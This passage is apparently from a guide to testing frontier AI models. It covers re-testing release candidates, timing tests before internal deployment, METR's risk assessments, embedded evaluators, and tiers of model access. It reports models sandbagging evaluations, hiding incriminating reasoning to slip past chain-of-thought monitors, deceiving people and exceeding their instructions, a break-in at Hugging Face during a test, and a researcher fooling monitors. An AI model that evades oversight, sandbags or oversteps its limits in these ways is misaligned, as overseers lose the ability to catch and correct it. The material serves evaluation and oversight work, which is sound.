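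3. Check the configuration of the release candidate before the testers start. The developer sends a few requests that the final safeguards should block and a few that they should allow. A check like this might have exposed the problem with GPT-5.5 while there was still time to supply another version.

4. Run the subset on the early version and the release candidate at the same time, with the same grader. The old scores may not be comparable. OpenAI changed its method of forecasting rule-breaking answers so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could no longer fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

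5. Decide how large a difference will reopen the full test, and write this down before anyone sees the results. People who have a launch date to meet will find it easy to explain away a bad number afterwards.

6. Save some expert time for new attacks on the release candidate. The repeated subset can find old weaknesses that have returned, but not weaknesses that further training has created.

### A worked comparison

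In a hypothetical example, a red team tests a checkpoint six weeks before launch and draws 200 harmful requests from the full test. Shortly before launch, it sends these requests to both the early checkpoint and the release candidate. The early checkpoint gives harmful answers to 12 requests, or 6%, and the release candidate to 22, or 11%.

| | Release candidate refuses | Release candidate answers harmfully |
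|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint refuses** | 172 | 16 |
| **Early checkpoint answers harmfully** | 6 | 6 |

The 178 requests on which the versions agree don't help show which is safer. Of the other 22, 16 got worse and 6 got better. If the two versions were equally safe, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6, in either direction, would be about 5%.

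The team had agreed to reopen the full test if this chance fell below 10%, so it reopens the test. If 13 requests had got worse and 9 had got better, the release candidate would have answered 16 harmfully, or 8%. The chance of a split at least that uneven is about 52%, so the team would not have reopened the test over the rise from 6% to 8%.

The 10% limit is looser than the 5% that scientists often use. OpenAI also used 10% when it compared forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, though with a different test because it was comparing overall rates. A loose limit makes sense here because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing, while a missed change reaches the public. If the team applies the rule separately to ten categories of harm, it should still expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

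The most dangerous requests need a stricter rule, since even one success matters. Suppose the team also picks ten severe hacking tasks that the early checkpoint never completed, and agrees to reopen the full cyber test if the release candidate completes any of them even once. It runs each task 20 times, and all 200 attempts fail. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 200 about 13% of the time (0.99^200), so the team can rule out a large jump in skill on these tasks but not a small one.

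## When in development to test

Re-testing the release candidate protects customers, but the developer's staff usually start using a model well before customers do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covered three unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. A red team that waited for a launch date would not yet have tested models that were already speeding up the company's research.

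An organiser can test at four moments, which differ in what the developer can still prevent.

| Moment | What a finding can still prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| During training | More training of a model that already misbehaves | The model keeps changing and may lack skills that it gains later |
| Before internal deployment | Harm done by the developer's own agents, or by staff using the model | Staff want the model at once, and the safeguards for customers may not exist yet |
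| Before public release | Misuse by customers and criminals | Staff may have used the model for months |
| At fixed intervals | Problems that build up between launches, including in models that never launch | A model may gain a dangerous skill just after an assessment |

### Why release may be the wrong gate

In January 2025 METR argued against relying mainly on tests before release, in a post called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Car makers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, so METR compared it with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before anyone puts them to use. It named three dangers that begin before release:

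- Theft. Once a developer has trained a model, someone can steal the weights. Taking the model off the public API, or stopping staff from using it, doesn't remove this danger.
- Internal misuse. Employees could secretly use the model for ideological or practical ends of their own.
- Loss of control. AI agents working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. This could happen even during training.

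METR wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build models that their safeguards couldn't handle.

An earlier test helps mainly with two of the three dangers. It can show whether agents try to escape their restrictions and what an employee could do with the model. But it does little against theft, because the weights already exist when the test starts. The developer needs good security before training, which is why METR emphasized forecasting so heavily.

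"External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He expected a capable misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) to cause harm during training or internal testing. A week earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

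Hobbhahn is right about models that cause harm on their own initiative, but his statement is too broad if it includes misuse, because criminals can't use a model through an API until it is released. METR accepted in its post that testing before release could prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and that such testing was probably necessary, though not sufficient.

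The break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence that testing earlier is not a complete solution, because the harm happened during a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring all help, but none solves the problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

### What a test before internal use can catch

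Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's staff will run 20,000 agent sessions a day with a new model, and the developer tests it in 1,000 similar sessions first. If the model tries to switch off its monitoring in one session in 500, the test has about an 86% chance of showing this at least once (1 − 0.998^1000). Delaying internal use until after the test avoids roughly 40 such attempts a day.

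If the model does this in one session in 100,000, the test has about a 1% chance of showing it, and staff will encounter an attempt about every five days. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as at work, so the real chance of detection is probably lower.

A test before internal use is therefore good at stopping common misbehaviour but often misses the rare kind. To catch rare misbehaviour, the developer has to monitor the model while it works, and someone has to check periodically that the monitoring is effective.

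### The case for waiting until release

One argument for testing late is that results from unfinished models can be misleading. Abilities can rise or fall between snapshots, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, so a model that passes a test halfway through training may simply not have developed the dangerous skill yet. This is a good reason not to clear a model for release based on an early test, but a weaker reason to skip testing before internal deployment. If a model can already write a company's code, it is developed enough to test on the tasks staff will give it.

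Developers also often build or tune classifiers for customer products near the end of development, so a red team may have no classifiers to test earlier. But these classifiers matter less for internal use, where the developer relies on limits on what agents can reach, monitoring of their actions, and security for the weights. A red team can test these safeguards before any customer product exists.

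Secrecy is harder to dismiss as a reason to delay outside testing, because outsiders who test a model months before launch learn the developer's plans, and each adds to the risk of a leak. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's January 2025 post conceded that openness sometimes reduces security and that keeping a model secret gives it some protection.

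Cost also limits expert testing. A developer can run automated tests on every checkpoint, but it can't afford weeks of expert work on each one, and Axios reports that rising computing costs are already putting financial pressure on outside testers. Reserving expert testing for the release candidate at least spends the money on the version that most people will use.

Release also has the advantage of a public date, which anyone can compare with the date of a test. Internal deployment usually spreads from a few researchers to whole departments, and a company can argue about when it became "widespread". A rule requiring tests before internal use needs a threshold, such as the first time the model runs as an agent with access to the company's code, and records that an outsider can check.

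### What developers have done

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4, but early access doesn't guarantee that testing comes before staff use the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of developers, OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment. They included METR's tests of whether the model could copy itself or sabotage its developer, and Apollo's tests for covert and deceptive actions. The results could still inform the public launch, but they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether GPT-5 was safe for its staff to use widely.

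xAI told the institute that all external tests of Grok 4 finished before broad internal deployment. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the same answer for outside tests of GLM-4.6 that covered scheming, hacking skill and the model's awareness of its own situation. Both are better answers than OpenAI's, but both are the companies' own accounts, and xAI didn't name its evaluators. OpenAI named nine testing organisations, so outsiders can check much more of what it says. For the models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute recorded no external testing before release at all.

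OpenAI had changed its procedure by the time of GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the model must pass before internal use. It also describes stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought. These measures cover much of what METR had asked for in 2025, since encryption addresses theft and monitoring addresses loss of control.

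It is hard to judge how strict the gate is, because the overview gives no pass mark, doesn't say who can overrule a failure, and mentions no outside check on this step. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when instructed to do so. A model with that skill might pass an alignment test it should fail. OpenAI stresses that it gave the instruction itself, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

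OpenAI ran a more realistic check, a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Replaying real work is a sensible test before internal deployment because it uses the tasks the model is about to receive. It also makes a large sample practical.

### Assessments that ignore the release calendar

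METR (2025) planned to periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems, rather than assess one model at a time. It ran a first pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and, once the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose, a public report on the industry.

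METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but couldn't have made it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists as evidence six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and incidents that the companies had reported privately. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios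 in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Since monitors can read much of a current model's reasoning, METR thought the same attack would be very hard for current models. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities.

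An ordinary pre-release test would probably have missed these weaknesses, because they were in the company's monitoring rather than in any one model. They would have remained through several launches until somebody looked for them.

The companies had a lot of control over the pilot. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it, and they could redact their own information. METR flagged redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important, partly to keep good relations. However, the companies couldn't veto the industry-wide report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval.

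### The second assessment: Anthropic, August to October 2026

In its next exercise, METR looked only at Anthropic and at the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The exercise lasted about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. What METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's own list, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

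METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to score, so progress on messier work may be slower.

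This was an audit of the company's research, not an attack on a model, but it affects how often anyone should test. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, about nine months after the first. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, nine months now bring about as much progress on these tasks as 18 months did before, so a fixed calendar allows more and more change between assessments. It would be safer to run the next one on a set date or once internal models' scores have risen by a set amount, whichever comes first.

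METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic doesn't tie to a particular launch. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Claude automating research was very low. METR's review of the August report found that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating, according to NDTV. The May review came three months after Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale, so it couldn't have delayed that launch, but it gave the public a second opinion on a claim that Anthropic had until then made largely alone.

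Readers have to take much of the second assessment on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express reports that the company also refused a small number of data requests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for keeping the details from the public, but it doesn't explain why a government or a second evaluator shouldn't see them.

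### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators and give them access like its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Evaluators who spend months inside a company can watch training and internal use as they happen, so the choice of a single testing date matters less.

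OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
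- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by reward), using checkpoints and monitoring records from the run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The two intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
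- Goodfire will study models' internals to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This gives testers access much earlier than a release test does. Apollo can test its claim about internal use only with records from inside the company. METR can see misbehaviour that appeared partway through training and was no longer visible later.

The publication terms are more restrictive. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't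 publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which removes the public check on the models that release testing misses.

### How far this falls short of the pledge

thezvi welcomed the agreements but called the access nothing like an employee's. The engagements are short pilots, and none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

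Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said Altman had overpromised and the company now wanted to walk the promise back quietly.

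OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

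The critics are right about the pledge. Employees can talk to colleagues without a list of approved names, and they can read Slack. The restriction matters because an assessor with a fixed scope can examine the training run it has received but may never hear about an incident elsewhere. An outsider would learn which records to ask for through casual conversation. OpenAI's control of the list also matters, since employees with bad news may not want to ask permission to share it. Still, a four-month study of training and internal use is far better than the week METR had with GPT-4.5, and Apollo's right to report refusals gives readers some warning of what is missing.

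Anthropic's programme has given outsiders less to judge. Amodei's September essay named METR as a suitable outside evaluator, according to NDTV, but on 5 November McCandlish said that METR's 11-week study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it. His statement, reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), gives no start date or findings for the embedded programme. In it, he promises that Anthropic will release its own report on the speed of its progress within weeks. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it will redact the embedded evaluators' findings as heavily as it redacted METR's. If it does, the public may learn very little of what the evaluators discover about its unreleased models.

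## Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let a few outsiders work inside the company. Most outside testers work from their own offices, using a login from the developer to send text to the model and read its replies. The tests they can run depend on what else the developer lets them see or change.

### What testers can do in each tier

The tier names come from software testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts the methods a tester might use as follows.

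| Tier | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, possibly with several checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought and a switch for the classifiers |
| Grey-box | See how probable the model considered each token (a word or piece of a word), what the classifiers returned, and some activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text); change how the software picks tokens; train the model further on their own data |
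| White-box | See and change all activations; compute gradients, which show how a small internal change would alter the output; train the model towards an objective of their own; study the classifiers separately |

"Black-box access" can describe a customer using the app or a tester with a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought and no classifiers, who can learn far more. Researchers also define the categories differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts further training as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary further training as grey-box. If a report says only that testers had "grey-box access", readers can't tell whether they could train the model. Casper and colleagues want audits to disclose the access and methods used, and a list of methods does this better than a category label.

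### What testers know

Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model as separate from access to it. They describe four kinds of information, which a developer can share in more or less detail.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics included that have both peaceful and harmful uses | The share of such material, and how much got past the filters | A full breakdown of the datasets and controlled searches of them |
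| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the scaffold |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and red-team transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them, with known weaknesses | Their design, thresholds and error rates | The classifiers themselves and the data used to train refusals |

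This information helps testers decide where to look. The security firm in the opening example might have thought of water plants if the developer had told it that the training data included manuals for their control software.

Information from the developer also helps testers interpret their own results. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were unusable because the model cheated so often. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, partly because OpenAI had shared Sol's scores on other benchmarks. But the independent assessment then relied partly on the company's own numbers. For an earlier model, OpenAI had only attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, which was less useful because METR couldn't see how close the two sets of results were.

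White-box access and access to the training data can't replace each other. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically excludes the training data. Charnock and colleagues expect that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, would be very hard to find by black-box testing even if testers had the full dataset.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

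The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. It refers to best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these standards.

| Level | Model access | Information | Suitable for | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the chain of thought | Mostly minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
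| AL2 | Adds grey-box methods such as token probabilities and training on custom data | More detail on deployment and internal tests | Significant jumps in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds white-box methods | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the test results | More innovative |

All three levels assume at least 20 business days with the model. Even AL1 includes fairly detailed information about safeguards, because the Code calls for evaluators to judge whether they work.

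Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum that developers who signed the Code must provide, but this minimum may be too lenient. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase, the Code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities). AL1 includes none of these, and full access to activations and gradients comes only at AL3. The examples don't oblige a developer to provide all of these in every test. But Charnock and colleagues infer the standards largely from what companies already do, so the standards will be low if companies give little access. They acknowledge that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

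Definitions of the access levels are also starting to diverge. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2. A developer that promises "AL1" should therefore say which definition it is using.

According to the institute, the Code also prohibits developers from undermining a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a developer could train the model on the test questions.

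### One answer in a million

Grey-box access can give testers token probabilities, for example. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a tester is worried about one specific dangerous answer that is five tokens long, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, or one in a million. If the model answers the question ten million times, it will give this answer about ten times.

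A tester with black-box access has to ask the question repeatedly. By the same calculation as in the water-plant example, a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once takes about three million samples. A tester with access to token probabilities can feed the model the question followed by that answer. The model computes all five token probabilities in a single pass, and the tester multiplies them to get the answer's probability.

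The result applies only to that wording. If the model could express the same dangerous content in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, it would produce one of them about once in 1,000 attempts. Roughly 3,000 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of including the dangerous content, while the measured probability of the one wording would still be one in a million. Sampling covers every wording, including those the tester hasn't thought of, so testers need both methods.

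The method is even harder to apply to models that reason before answering, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. A single pass gives the answer's probability after only one chain of thought, so the tester would have to sample many and average the results. The method also requires an interface that returns probabilities for text the tester supplies, which not every interface does.

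### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can show why a model did something. If a model fails a hacking exercise, its reasoning may show that it never found the flaw, or that it found the flaw and decided not to use it. The score would be the same in both cases, but only the first suggests that the model lacks the skill.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. UK AISI could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated grader flagged some possible sabotage, but the researchers checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand and found only false alarms.

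Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5% with it off, compared with 17.1% and 12.7% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. Some of the increase with reasoning on is probably suspicion that the model would otherwise not have voiced, although reasoning might also make a model more suspicious. The researchers had less information about GPT-5, so their finding of no sabotage is somewhat less certain for GPT-5 than for the Claude models.

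Chains of thought are also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the chain of thought should remain useful on hard tasks, where the model has to reason in writing. On easier tasks, innocent-looking reasoning is now weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

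METR had worried about something like this in June. It found Sol's fairly open cheating reassuring in one respect, because a company that catches such misbehaviour would probably catch worse. If later models showed far fewer of these faults, METR would suspect they might have learned to evade detection. Astra breaks fewer rules than Sol and reveals less in its reasoning. Its better behaviour could come from better training or better concealment. METR said an ordinary pre-release evaluation couldn't settle the question, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI also wants auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

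### Does deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues made the founding argument for deeper access in 2024, when outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box. They gave three main reasons:

- A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter.
- Testers can't study the parts of a system separately, for example the filters apart from the model.
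- The results depend on the testers' questions. A developer that knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight published methods to make a small open model, Llama 3 8B, "unlearn" hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for some of the resulting models.

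| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning method with the best overall rating | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning method most resistant to tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A black-box red team would have seen the best-rated method hold the model's score at 28%, close to chance, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But most of it was still in the weights. Tampering restored almost all of it, and as few as 16 steps of further training could bring it back. The method that best resisted tampering damaged the model so much that it could barely write fluently.

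Tampering attacks matter for closed models as well as open or stolen ones, even though customers of a closed model can't change its weights. Che and colleagues found that models easier to tamper with were generally also easier to attack through prompts. Tampering by further training usually did better than the best prompt attack, so it gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt attack could achieve. The study used small models, so the relationship may not hold as well for frontier ones.

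Auditing games test investigators more directly. One team hides something in a model, and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and had been trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

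Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, increased one team's access in stages in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, to mislead the investigators.

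The blue team first had 160 person-hours and access to the models' weights, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and it recommended one of the sandbagging models as the only one fit to deploy. A detector based on the models' activations had correctly flagged one model as sandbagging, but it also raised false alarms over the odd habits, so the team didn't rely on it.

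The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had recommended, because training on a single worked example from the test sharply raised that model's score. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train them all. Later analysis showed that training on one example restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. This sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. The experiment had only one blue team, and it may be harder to restore the full ability of models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

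Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which let them run the exercise more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and gave the agent different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers.

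White-box tools did worse than black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with more thorough training in concealment, they lowered it by almost four percentage points, probably in part because the agent chased false leads. One white-box tool helped the agent notice a model's bias against AI regulation, raising its success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

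These results don't refute Casper and colleagues. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and skilled people might get more from the same tools. Some of the "black-box" tools needed control over the raw format of the input, which a chat window doesn't provide. For the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Deeper access therefore seems to help only when the testers already know how to use it. An organiser who can't get full access should probably ask first for a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought, control over the input format and permission to train the model. Access to activations is worth requesting if someone on the team has already used them to find a hidden behaviour, preferably in a blind trial.

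### What outside testers have received

The deepest access that developers and evaluators have reported is still mostly black-box, by Charnock and colleagues' definition.

| Model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Filters off |
| Grok 4 | Not named | Helpful-only or base model |
| GLM-4.6 | A research academy under China's industry ministry | Helpful-only or base model |
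| GPT-5 | Nine organisations | Helpful-only or base model; no full chain of thought in UK AISI's sabotage tests |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Full chain of thought |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Railfree version and raw chain of thought |

Developers have sometimes given testers information that goes beyond their access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown UK AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores, design details and known weaknesses. For Sol, METR also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk.

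Developers have offered parts of AL2 before, including token probabilities and training on custom data, so Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models, agreed in November, is a step in that direction, though it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

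### Leaks, reconstruction and staff time

Developers' most serious objection to white-box access is that outsiders could leak the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone published them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer can't recall weights after that.

Testers could also learn a model's secrets without access to its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients could reveal more, possibly even some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

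Hurel and colleagues mapped such risks with 39 experts, consulted in workshops and individually. They rated a risk high if the access is a main way to cause the harm, medium if it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only a little. These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they saw no relevant risk.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Altering it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
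|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google funded the project. The matrix doesn't cover government evaluators such as UK AISI or show how much risk a tester adds to what already exists. Any paying customer can attack the safeguards through prompts, so a tester with ordinary access adds little to the risk behind that high rating except a written record of what worked, which needs more protection than the login does.

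The main reply to these objections is that testers can use a model's internals without receiving a copy. There are three ways to arrange this:

- Remote interfaces. Testers send their computations to the developer's servers and get back only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if testers can run anything they like but can't copy the weights.
- On-site work. Testers use the developer's computers on its premises, with screening, escorts and document rooms, as in other industries that undergo outside inspection.
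- Secure enclaves. Protected hardware runs the test without exposing the weights to the testers. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time and aren't efficient enough for large computations.

A remote interface would prevent a leak like LLaMA's, because researchers would have no file to publish. It protects less well against reconstruction, since the results carry information. Developers can log every session, limit how much data testers extract and make logins expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend expiry for every kind of access, because stolen or forgotten logins make the other risks worse. The same precautions apply when testers change a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the riskiest kind of access overall. If testers work on an isolated copy, their changes don't reach customers.

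Security concerns are a strong reason not to hand out model weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold the raw chain of thought or token probabilities from a few vetted testers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also argues for black-box testing on practical grounds, because it carries fewer risks and the same test keeps working when the developer changes the model's architecture. That makes it a good minimum for every release, including those that don't justify more access.

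Providing access takes staff time, because someone has to build the interfaces, vet the testers and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison for each evaluation. Some extra access saves time, such as token probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer samples and so partly make up for a short testing window. Large amounts of documentation take time to read, which testers with only a few days don't have.

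## Fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding for testers

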